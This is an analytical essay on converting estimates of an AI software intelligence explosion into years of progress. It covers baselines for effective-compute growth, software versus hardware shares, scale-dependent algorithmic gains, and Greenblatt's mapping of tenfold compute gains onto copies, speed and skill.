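The price of using AI models has also fallen about 10-fold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, which Forethought calculates is a 500-fold drop. The similarity to the usual baseline is a coincidence, because the price is what customers pay to run a finished model, whereas the baseline is about training.

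Price and training efficiency can move separately. A developer can train a small model for longer than is efficient, using extra training compute to get a model that is cheaper to run. The price then falls even though training efficiency has got worse. A developer can also lower the price by using a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins reduce prices without any change in software.

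There is also no settled way to convert a fall in running costs into a gain in training efficiency. The main text of Forethought's paper assumes that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level. A footnote instead uses a scaling law for language models, which implies that halving running costs takes four times the effective training compute. A tenfold fall in running costs therefore corresponds to a tenfold gain in training efficiency under the first rule and a hundredfold gain under the second.

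Forethought uses running costs in a separate calculation of how fast the AI workforce grows at a fixed level of ability. If models become 10 times cheaper to run each year and the compute for running them grows 2.5 times, companies can run 25 times as many copies each year. Dividing orders of magnitude of training efficiency by this growth rate would give a meaningless number of years.

### How the rate changes the number of years

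The table below uses different baselines to convert 6 and 16 OOMs, the two ends of Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve after ASARA, into years of progress. Every baseline except the first assumes that training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Efficiency growth behind it | Years in 6 OOMs | Years in 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Usual round figure | 6.0 | 16.0 |
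| 15 times | 3 times | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| 30 times | 6 times | 4.1 | 10.8 |
| 50 times | 10 times | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| 80 times | 16 times | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| 300 times | 60 times | 2.4 | 6.5 |

The choice of baseline has a smaller effect on the number of years because the calculation uses the logarithm of the growth rate. Raising the baseline from 10 to 300 times a year, a 30-fold increase, reduces the number of years by only 60%. Small disagreements about the rate, such as whether compute grows 4.5 or 5 times a year, therefore matter little.

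Forethought's thresholds are more sensitive to the choice of growth rate. At 10 times a year, ten years of progress is 10 OOMs, less than the median distance of 11 OOMs to effective limits. At 30 times a year, it is 14.8 OOMs, close to the upper end of the range. At 80 times a year, it is 19 OOMs, more than software could gain in any run of the simulation. If the distance to effective limits stayed the same, a forecaster who adopted MIRI's lower figure would have to assign zero probability to ten years of progress in one year.

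That conclusion would be a mistake, because the distance would probably change. The gain and the baseline have to use the same definition of efficiency, but the last two rows of the table mix two different definitions.

If a software explosion improves pre-training efficiency by 6 OOMs, that is 12.6 years of software progress at the historical rate of 3x a year. Now suppose post-training has been adding another 3x a year, an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, which gives no reasoning for it. The baseline for software rises to 9x a year, and 6 OOMs becomes 6.3 years of progress. The explosion appears half as large only because the calculation counts post-training gains in ordinary years but leaves them out of the explosion. If post-training improves in step with pre-training during the explosion too, the full gain is 12 OOMs, which is again 12.6 years.

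Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a baseline of "over 10x" without post-training and "more than 30x" with it. Either can count as one year of progress, as long as the gain being measured includes the same kinds of improvement.

MIRI's catch-up rate is the wrong rate to divide Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs by, though MIRI's figures may well be right about catching up. The rate describes how little compute developers need to repeat an old result, while Forethought's OOMs are about training better models. Distillation illustrates the difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT while using about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30 times, but it depended on BERT already existing and didn't produce a better model than BERT. Redwood Research expects catch-up gains to be easier at first.

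### Which years count as recent

Forethought's baseline covers 2020 to 2024. Capability measures that don't require estimates of training compute suggest that progress has been faster since then.

Ho and colleagues found that progress on their combined scale sped up in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. With k at 0.168, these slopes are equivalent to effective compute growing 8-fold a year before the change and 60-fold a year after. A gain of 6 OOMs would equal 6.6 years of progress at the earlier pace and 3.4 at the later one. The usual figure of 10-fold growth a year therefore fits the period before April 2024 quite well, and that period covers most of Forethought's window.

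The conversion assumes that extra compute brought the same benefit before and after the change, which may be wrong. The change itself is also uncertain. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data containing no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The result also fell just short of 2, the threshold they had set for calling a change an acceleration.

Later data support the finding. Epoch AI applies the same method to its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. An explosion that added 30 points would be nearly four years of progress at the old rate and two at the new one. The index doesn't show a further acceleration, though. The 2026 edition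 of the Epoch AI dashboard shows growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The other main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this horizon had doubled about every 200 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. An explosion that lengthened the horizon a thousandfold, or ten doublings, would count as about five and a half years of progress at the longer doubling time and 2.4 years at the shorter one.

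In March 2026, a correction to METR's method lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, because 20% is a third of a doubling and the horizon had doubled about eight times since the start of 2024. A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the newest model on its chart had already reached.

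Other estimates of the doubling time from 2026 are longer than 89 days. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic gave an estimate of roughly four months. At four months per doubling, ten doublings would equal 3.3 years of progress. All of these doubling times are well below the long-run average, which is good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, though how much faster is uncertain.

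The latest years alone may be a poor guide, because a short window contains few frontier models and one unusual change can dominate it. Reasoning models may have been such a change. According to the Epoch AI essay, early versions brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, and developers can't introduce the same idea twice. However, Ho and colleagues date the change of pace to several months before the first reasoning models came out. Redwood Research adds that METR's trend stayed surprisingly smooth while the source of the gains was changing, which suggests that new ideas tend to replace old ones as the old ones run out.

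Comparing well-known models gives an even less reliable baseline. Forethought estimates that effective training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came out about four years apart. That is 18 to 32 times a year. Including post-training brings the total to about ten million, or 56 times a year. These rates are far above 10 times a year, even though they come from before the apparent change of pace. This is largely because GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Compute alone therefore grew 10 times a year, twice the trend for frontier language models. A reader who thinks of a year of progress as a quarter of the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is using a larger unit than most forecasts do.

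### AI help and missing compute data

The most recent years have another drawback as a baseline. AI systems were already helping with AI research, for example by writing code, so some of the measured progress came from the feedback loop that the forecast is about.

If AI has sped up software progress only slightly, removing its contribution from the growth rate changes the number of years little. In the gradual variant of Forethought's simulation, AI starts by adding 10% to the pace of software progress. Suppose AI had already added that much in a period when efficiency grew 3 times a year and compute 4.5 times. Without AI, efficiency would have grown 2.7 times a year, and a gain of 6 OOMs would equal 5.5 years instead of 5.3. But suppose AI had doubled the pace of software progress in a period when efficiency grew 10 times a year and compute 5 times. Then 6 OOMs would equal 3.5 years at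 the measured rate and 5 years at the rate without AI.

AI help can also lead to double counting. The simulation multiplies the recent pace of software progress by the speed-up from ASARA. If ASARA makes research 8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and existing tools already make it 20% faster, then ASARA makes research only 6.7 times as fast as the recent pace. A forecaster who multiplies the recent pace by 8 counts the existing tools twice.

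Ending the baseline before 2024 excludes most of AI's help with research, but it also leaves out the years that readers remember best. A baseline without AI help is suitable for showing how much an explosion would add to human research, and one that includes it for showing how different the explosion would feel from the present.

Data for 2026 are also incomplete. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Companies may have carried out runs of that size without publishing the figures, or growth may have slowed. Some evidence for a slowdown comes from the Epoch AI essay, which reports that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Data on post-training are even scarcer, and according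 to the essay, too few figures are public to work out a trend.

Missing compute figures affect the baseline as a whole less than its two parts. Researchers can still measure how much frontier models improved on benchmarks and use an older value of k to convert that improvement into effective compute. But they can't tell how much of the improvement came from software, which matters for converting overall years into software years. The older value of k also becomes harder to defend as companies move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because extra compute may no longer bring the same benefit.

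### Giving the baseline a date

Estimates are changing so quickly that the meaning of "recent" depends on when someone makes a forecast. At 50 times a year, which is now a defensible baseline, ten years of progress at the usual rate become 5.9 years. A forecaster using the older rate in 2025 and another using the newer rate in 2026 could therefore expect the same explosion but report numbers about four years apart.

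A baseline that is updated every year could even hide an explosion that began slowly. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM in the first year, 1.5 in the second, 2.25 in the third, and so on, with growth rising by 50% each year. Forecasters who always compare the current year with the previous one would report 1.5 years of progress every year. With the first year as a fixed baseline, they would report 7.6 years of progress in the sixth year.

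Naming the period and the rate keeps the meaning of the measure fixed, whatever happens to AI afterwards. An example is "ten years of progress at the 2020–2024 rate of 10 times a year". Readers who prefer another baseline can convert this back to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and divide by their own rate in OOMs per year.

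## How the split between hardware and software changes the conversion

Forethought halves years of software progress to get years of overall progress. The half is its assumed *software share*, the fraction of recent progress that came from software. If compute grows by a factor of h each year and training efficiency by a factor of s, then:

software share = log(s) / (log(h) + log(s))

On a logarithmic scale, compute and efficiency count equally. If both double, effective compute quadruples, and each accounts for half of the rise.

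An ordinary year brings log(h) + log(s) OOMs, and the hardware part of that stops in a software intelligence explosion. In a year when software improves f times as fast, the gain is f × log(s). Dividing this by the gain of an ordinary year gives a simple rule:

overall years gained per calendar year = software speed-up × software share

If software accounts for 50% of recent AI progress, an 8-fold speed-up in software progress gives four years of AI progress in one year. A 2-fold speed-up gives only one year of AI progress, because the extra software progress just replaces what growing compute used to contribute.

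When the speed changes during the year, the rule applies to the average speed, which is 6.5 for the first year of the median run in Forethought's simulation.

### Faster software progress and the two conversions

The table below assumes compute has been growing fivefold a year. Its efficiency rates run from the usual figure of 3 times a year to the top of MIRI's range for catching up with existing models. The third and fourth columns describe a year in which software improves steadily at 8 times its recent pace.

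| Efficiency growth per year | Software share | OOMs gained in the year | Overall years gained in the year | Overall years in a fixed gain of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 6 times | 53% | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 16 times | 63% | 9.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 60 times | 72% | 14.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

A higher rate of recent software progress lowers the number of years in the fifth column, because it makes the baseline larger, but raises the number in the fourth. The gain in the fourth column is eight times the recent software pace, so it grows with that pace, and software also makes up more of the progress in an ordinary year.

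Both effects matter in Forethought's model, which has a speed-up and a distance to effective limits in OOMs. A forecaster who raises the estimate of recent software progress should therefore expect a faster explosion that contains fewer years in total. At 60 times a year, a steady speed-up of 8 would cover the median distance of 11 OOMs in about nine months, and the whole explosion would amount to 4.4 years of progress. (This assumes that the 11 OOMs and the 60 times a year measure the same kind of efficiency, which they probably don't.)

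Software's share of progress is less uncertain than the speed-up. Raising efficiency growth from 3 to 60 times a year changes the result by a factor of less than two, while Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, 2 to 32, spans a factor of 16. But the share has a large effect on the chance of ten years of progress in one year, which requires an average speed-up of 25 if the share is 41% and 16 if it is 63%. About 9% of the initial speed-ups in Forethought's distribution are at least 25, and 25% are at least 16. For three years of progress in one year, the proportions are 53% at the lower share and 69% at the higher. These figures approximate the simulation's results. At a share of 50%, the same method comes within about three percentage points of them.

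### Evidence for a share near one half

Older estimates put software's share below one half. Training compute for language models grew by about 7 OOMs in the decade or so to 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that efficiency grew by a factor of 22,000, or 4.3 OOMs, over the same period, which makes software's share 38%. The paper concluded that growing compute had "likely dominated" recent gains. A statistical breakdown of the same data attributed between 5% and 40% of the gains to software, and only 5% to 15% in later years. Anson Ho, the study's first author, doesn't consider that decline robust. He has since informally put the share at about 50%, largely because the original data left out post-training.

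Estimates that cover more kinds of software improvement are mostly a little above one half:

- Redwood Research's figures of 4.5 times a year for efficiency and 3.5 for compute give 55%.
- Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark scale gives 54%. The result is 45% or 67% if they rely on a single family of LLaMA models to estimate the benefit of extra compute.
- A forecaster on the *AI 2027* team began with efficiency growth of 4 times a year and compute growth of 4.5 times, which gives 48%. He then raised the efficiency figure to 6.3, a rough allowance for methods that save more compute in larger training runs, and reached 55%.
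- The Epoch AI essay's best guess of 10 times a year for efficiency gives 59% if compute grows fivefold. Its 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times a year, gives shares from 30% to 71%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters used overlapping data and consulted one another. The formula also keeps software's share near 50%. If compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency would have to grow 125-fold a year for the share to reach 75%. Still, a share of 50% to 60% fits recent years better than the older figures, which leave out most of post-training.

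Software's share also depends on how fast hardware improved in the baseline period. If compute growth slowed to 1.5 times a year while efficiency kept growing 4.5 times, the share would rise to 79%. A software speed-up of 8 would then count as 6.3 years of progress in one. This figure would be higher because a baseline year would contain less total progress, even though software would be improving no faster than before.

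Forethought's own figures don't all fit a software share of 50%. Its six-month doubling time for training efficiency gives a 50% share if effective compute grows 16-fold a year, but 60% at the usual tenfold. With a 60% share, the median run would produce 3.9 years of progress in its first year instead of 3.25.

### Two uses of the same assumption

Forethought also uses the 50% share to estimate one of the simulation's inputs. Five AI researchers answered a survey about how much ASARA would speed up AI progress. Their answers to the direct question ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought divides this mean by one half to get a software speed-up of 10. When the researchers considered separate sources of speed-up, the mean was 14, and the same division gives 28.

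For these survey answers, the two uses of the share cancel out. If ASARA makes overall AI progress five times as fast, a calendar year contains five years of progress whatever the share is. At a share of 41%, Forethought would have inferred a software speed-up of 12.3, and multiplying that by 41% gives 5 again.

The cancellation doesn't apply to estimates that describe software directly, such as the 15 from the economic equation, or to the median of 8, which Forethought chose by judgement. Users can change the share in the model's online tool, but they should then also reconsider the initial speed-up, because part of the evidence for it depends on the share.

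Dividing by the share also assumes that the researchers imagined compute staying constant. If they imagined it growing as usual, hardware would supply half a year of the five and software would have to supply the other 4.5, which implies a software speed-up of 9. This makes little difference to the average answer, but it reduces the lowest one from 4 to 3.

The model also uses 0.5 as the weight of human or AI labour in software research, relative to compute for experiments. This parameter is unrelated to the software share.

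### Gains that grow with scale

The formula for the share treats hardware and software as separate factors. This works only if a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A method that halves the compute needed for a small model would also have to halve it for a large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They first changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate results, so some of the gains evidently overlap.

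They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of most current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 and got a factor of about 77.

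By contrast, the improvements made to Transformers after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size in the experiments. The researchers found one other change that saves more as training runs grow, the switch from an early scaling law to the later Chinchilla scaling law. Developers following the early law put too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more training text.

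Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these results to the training runs of 2023.

| Improvement | Saving in compute | Does the saving grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other improvements combined | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | about 3,360 times | Mostly |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could be as small as 20-fold.

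Earlier work attributed a much smaller share of efficiency gains to the Transformer because it treated the Transformer's saving as constant. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated the saving at a factor of 7, or about 20% of all efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale, but warned that this might be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the Transformer accounts for 72%.

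When a method's efficiency advantage depends on scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method researchers compare it with. Suppose a company discovers nothing new and trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute. Its software appears to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but shows zero growth compared with a simpler Transformer, because it stays exactly twice as efficient.

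If efficiency depends on scale, no single multiplier converts training compute into effective compute. A figure such as "6 OOMs of effective compute" is precise only if it comes with a reference method and the amount of compute at which the comparison applies.

### What a frozen stock of hardware would lose

A software share measured while compute was rising includes some gains that also needed larger training runs. Those gains stop if the hardware stops growing.

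Suppose compute grew 5-fold a year and measured efficiency 6-fold, so software accounted for 53% of progress. Suppose also that larger training runs alone made existing methods 63% more efficient each year, a figure taken from the comparison with LSTMs only as an illustration. With hardware frozen, the same research would then improve efficiency 3.7-fold a year. That is 38% of an ordinary year's progress, so an 8-fold speed-up would produce 3.1 years of progress in one year instead of 4.2. A fixed gain of 6 OOMs would still equal 4.1 years, because total progress in an ordinary year is the same and only the split between hardware and software has changed.

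Forethought makes a similar correction when it multiplies r, the returns to research, by 9/16 to allow for fixed hardware. The fraction reflects a slower estimate of software progress, but Forethought doesn't adjust the recent pace that its simulation multiplies. If the full correction applied to that pace too, a 50% software share would fall to 28%, and a speed-up of 8 would give about two and a quarter years of AI progress in one year. That is probably too low, because the fraction comes from image recognition and the researchers who estimated ASARA's effect may already have allowed for fixed hardware.

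Chan and colleagues also expect r to be lower than historical estimates when compute is fixed or grows slowly, because past gains that researchers attribute to software may have come from rising compute or depended on it. A forecast that uses historical figures without correction could therefore overstate both the initial pace of progress and how much it accelerates.

However, the argument applies only to gains that depend on hardware continuing to grow. Very large training runs would already be possible when an explosion began. If AI systems then discovered a design that improved on its predecessors as much as the Transformer did, they could immediately get the full saving available at that scale. They would miss only the further saving that the design would have brought on larger hardware. Software could therefore advance a long way on fixed hardware if such discoveries came often enough,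 but Gundlach and colleagues found only two large scale-dependent improvements in a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the Epoch AI essay describes their conclusions as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of compute. They acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when they varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gains.

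### Post-training and better data

One reply is that these estimates miss much of software's contribution to AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues study only pre-training and stop at 2023, so they exclude reasoning models and most reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of r also leave out post-training and scaffolding, so the true value would be higher. The Epoch AI essay adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if software gains depend mainly on larger training runs.

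Post-training may depend on scale too. The essay cites experiments in which better reinforcement learning algorithms gave larger gains as training continued. It also suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. If hardware were frozen, these methods would still work, because models would already be large enough. But growing compute may account for part of their past contribution, as it may for the Transformer's.

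Better training data may explain much of the remaining progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever growth in compute does not explain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the effect of better models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with that of better data. The comparison starts with a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. By 2025, public datasets were far larger and used trained classifiers to choose useful text. Better data contributed more than better models in this comparison, although the essay warns against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered.

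If data is the main source of progress, software might keep improving on fixed hardware. But some of the improvement so far has relied on compute that efficiency estimates leave out. When a large model teaches a smaller one, for instance, the estimates usually include only the compute used to train the smaller one. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including work by human specialists. During an explosion, AI systems would have to produce similar data themselves, using some of the fixed hardware.

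### Learning from small experiments

Researchers may also find better methods without many large experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) include this possibility in their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, though their main concern is that limited compute could keep the speed-up itself small. If researchers can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same hardware. In the model, this ability doesn't change whether an explosion can happen if it stays constant, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting from small runs. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such predictions.

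Small experiments are least reliable for the improvements that matter most here, those whose benefit grows with scale. Such methods may look unimpressive in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some might even make small models worse while improving large ones. Frozen hardware would make it somewhat easier to identify these methods. When training runs grow every year, researchers have to predict results at scales nobody has tried. If the largest possible run stayed the same size, AI researchers could compare their predictions with earlier full-scale runs and learn which small tests to trust.

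## What one year of progress is said to add in capability

Readers can't tell from a number of years or orders of magnitude what the resulting AI could do. Some authors point to the improvement between familiar models and ask readers to imagine another of the same size. Others estimate how many more AI systems a company could run after the gain, and how much faster and better those systems would think.

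### Comparison with earlier models

Forethought gives round figures of three years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and three more from ChatGPT to o3. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o3 in April 2025, so the first gap was nearly four years and the second about two and a half, for a total of about six.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains a threefold acceleration in the same way. This pilot survey asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) to imagine the progress of the previous three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year.

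GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs but couldn't reliably answer a question. ChatGPT answered questions and wrote short programs, and o3 scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own field. Three years of progress in one year might therefore be about as large a change as the step from one of these models to the next, all of it from software. The comparison doesn't show which new abilities would appear, and it assumes that equal gains in effective compute bring equal gains in capability, which some researchers doubt.

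What a year of progress adds also depends on the starting point. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were far below expert level, and much of the improvement users noticed came from AI learning to do things many people could already do. The explosion Forethought describes begins with AI that matches top human experts in every part of AI research, so the same amount of progress would take it beyond the best people. Forethought concludes that the result would be significantly superhuman in many broad domains. That follows if progress continues to add ability at that level, but earlier models provide no example of what such ability would look like.

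A closer comparison would use the period just before the explosion, when AI passes through the range of human experts. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a June 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, explains how this could work. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers. Five more years of progress would then add two and a half times that gap. If AI is already speeding up research during those two years, they contain more than two years of progress at the normal pace, so five more years would add less. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AI crosses the gap in one year at three times the normal pace, so the gap equals three years of progress and five more years add only about 1.7 times the gap. Forecasters can't apply this method until they know how long AI took to cross the gap.

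### Dividing up a tenfold gain

Most of Greenblatt's post works from effective compute instead. He assumes that AI has already automated AI research, and estimates that each further tenfold gain in effective compute would bring all of the following:

- 3 times as many copies running at once
- 1.25 times the thinking speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals

Rank here means position among everyone in a profession, from best to worst. A 20-fold improvement in rank, for example, takes an AI from the level of the 2,000th best software engineer to that of the 100th best. Greenblatt treats equal ratios as equal improvements, at least within the top quarter of a profession, so going from 1,000th to 100th counts the same as going from 10th to 1st. An AI that is already level with the best person can improve by another step of that size, which can be pictured as matching the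 best person from ten Earths.

In a later comment, Greenblatt clarified that he means tenfold gains from better algorithms, not from ten times as much hardware. Some algorithmic advances make a model cheaper or faster to run without making it more capable. Developers can therefore improve cost, speed and quality together more easily than they can greatly improve just one.

Greenblatt doesn't derive the factors of 3 and 1.25. He speculates that the combination is achievable, though not necessarily the best one. He includes extra copies because companies will probably run many copies of weaker, cheaper models anyway, and because some work benefits more from extra copies than from extra intelligence. Training runs also have to get shorter as progress speeds up, which favours smaller and faster models.

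### The evidence on quality

Greenblatt has more evidence for the gain in quality, but he measures it differently, in *standard deviations* (SDs), which describe how widely people's abilities vary. If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 SDs, along with the same increases in copies and speed. He looked at four kinds of evidence.

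| Comparison | SDs per tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics competitions | about 1 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 |

The first comparison uses exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on AP calculus. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

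In the second, each of OpenAI's reasoning models was about one SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. One reader objected that these figures cover only reinforcement learning. If o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, its total was less than twice that of o1, and the gain per OOM would be several times as large. Greenblatt replied that his estimate was probably only slightly too low, because reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement on this kind of task.

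AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations from a little under three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. But a model's progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Go programs as a whole took longer to pass through the human range.

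The estimate from brains uses the weak correlation between brain size and IQ. A one-SD increase in brain size is about 12% more volume and is associated with about 0.3 SDs more IQ. Multiplying brain size by ten takes about 20 such increases, which would add 6 SDs of IQ. If a larger brain also needs proportionally more training data, ten times the compute allows only about a threefold increase in size, and the gain falls to 3 SDs. Greenblatt gives this calculation little weight, but it raises his best guess somewhat.

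The comparison of AI models is the most relevant evidence, and it points to 1 SD rather than 1.2. Greenblatt's later reasons for the higher figure include that the other comparisons raise the estimate, and that AI that has automated AI research has probably reached a stage where extra effective compute brings larger gains. He thinks the figure for today's models is probably substantially lower, so his decomposition shouldn't be used to describe an ordinary recent year.

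Another reader of the post estimated a gain of 0.9 SDs a year directly from the virology test, where GPT-4 Turbo was at the 43rd percentile of experts and o3 at the 94th. The reader dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it that November. With the later date, the gain is about 1.2 SDs a year. If effective compute grows 10 to 15 times a year, this is about 1 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. The estimate fits the other AI results, but it comes from one test in one field.

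Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work. He puts his estimate at perhaps a bit above 1 SD "with huge error bars", and says he would be sympathetic to a lower one.

### Rank and standard deviations beyond the human range

Greenblatt thinks SDs are the better measure overall. Rank may work better near the level of the best people, where he expects SDs to overestimate the rate of progress. Above that level, he thinks rank underestimates it.

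Greenblatt's main example is Go. The best Go program that anyone could train today with 10²⁵ FLOP might be only 3 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute beyond the first programs to beat the best human. By the rank measure, a lead of 3 OOMs would make it equal to the best player from 8,000 Earths, but he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

The two measures differ widely after a gain of 6 OOMs. Greenblatt supposes that AI starts at the level of the 100th best person in a typical research field. Six 20-fold improvements in rank amount to about 8 OOMs. The first 2 OOMs of rank would make the AI as good as the best person in the field, and the other 6 would make it as good as the best person from a million Earths.

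To measure capability in standard deviations (SDs), Greenblatt uses a profession of 2 million people, in which the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. AI starts 1 SD below that person and gains 7.2 SDs from 6 orders of magnitude, reaching about 11 SDs above the median. On a bell curve, it would take about 10²¹ Earths to find one person that good. Greenblatt expects human variation to run out at 7 to 9 SDs, which would mean no such person could exist. He uses the bell curve only to extrapolate from whatever makes some people better than others.

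### The six-year example

Forethought uses Greenblatt's figures to describe six years of progress, or 6 OOMs at its rate of tenfold growth a year. Greenblatt counts the same gain as about five years because he puts recent growth at 15-fold a year. At Forethought's rate, the gains build up as follows.

| Years of overall progress | Copies | Thinking speed | Improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.25 times | 20 times |
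| 3 | 27 times | 2 times | 8,000 times |
| 6 | about 730 times | 3.8 times | 64 million times |

Greenblatt rounds the last row to 1,000 times as many copies, 4 times the speed and 8 OOMs of rank. Forethought applies the rounded figures to a company with 30,000 AI systems, each at the level of a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have these systems if ASARA replaced each of 1,000 researchers with 30 of them. After six years of progress, it has 30 million systems thinking at 120 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives an AI workforce equivalent to 3.6 billion people, up from 900,000, and each system is also much better than any human researcher.

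Greenblatt's own version begins with 20,000 systems at 50 times human speed and ends with 20 million at 200 times. He gets the starting speed by multiplying 5 for faster thinking by 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using computing power more flexibly, then rounding 60 down to 50. He expects the final systems to outcompete humanity in any field limited mainly by the amount, speed or quality of thinking. He also gives them about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

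The example describes a larger explosion than Forethought's main forecast of three years of progress in one, which is the middle row of the table. Under that forecast, a company starting with 30,000 systems would end up with about 800,000, thinking at 60 times human speed. The two are easy to confuse because the forecast's three years of overall progress equal six years of *software* progress, and the example uses six years of overall progress.

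### From eight OOMs of rank to 2.7 gaps

Forethought also compares the improvement in quality with differences between people. It says that each of the final systems would be further above the top human expert than the top expert is above a median one, by a factor of about 3. The unrounded figure is 2.7, and it depends on four assumptions:

- Each tenfold gain in effective compute improves rank 20-fold, or by 1.3 OOMs. Six such gains make 7.8 OOMs, rounded to 8.
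- The median expert is the 1,000th best in the field. The gap between median and top is then a factor of 1,000, or 3 OOMs of rank, and 8 divided by 3 is 2.7.
- Equal ratios of rank are equal improvements in ability, even beyond the best human.
- The AI starts level with the top expert.

The second assumption implies a field of about 2,000 people. In Greenblatt's profession of 2 million, the median person is the millionth best, so the gap between the median and the best is 6 orders of magnitude, and the same improvement equals only 1.3 gaps.

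Replacing rank with SDs makes less difference. In a field of 2,000, the best person is about 3.3 SDs above the median, so 7.2 SDs is 2.2 times the gap between them. In a profession of 2 million, it is 1.4 times the gap. The measures give very different numbers of Earths but similar numbers of gaps, because the choice of measure also changes the size of the gap.

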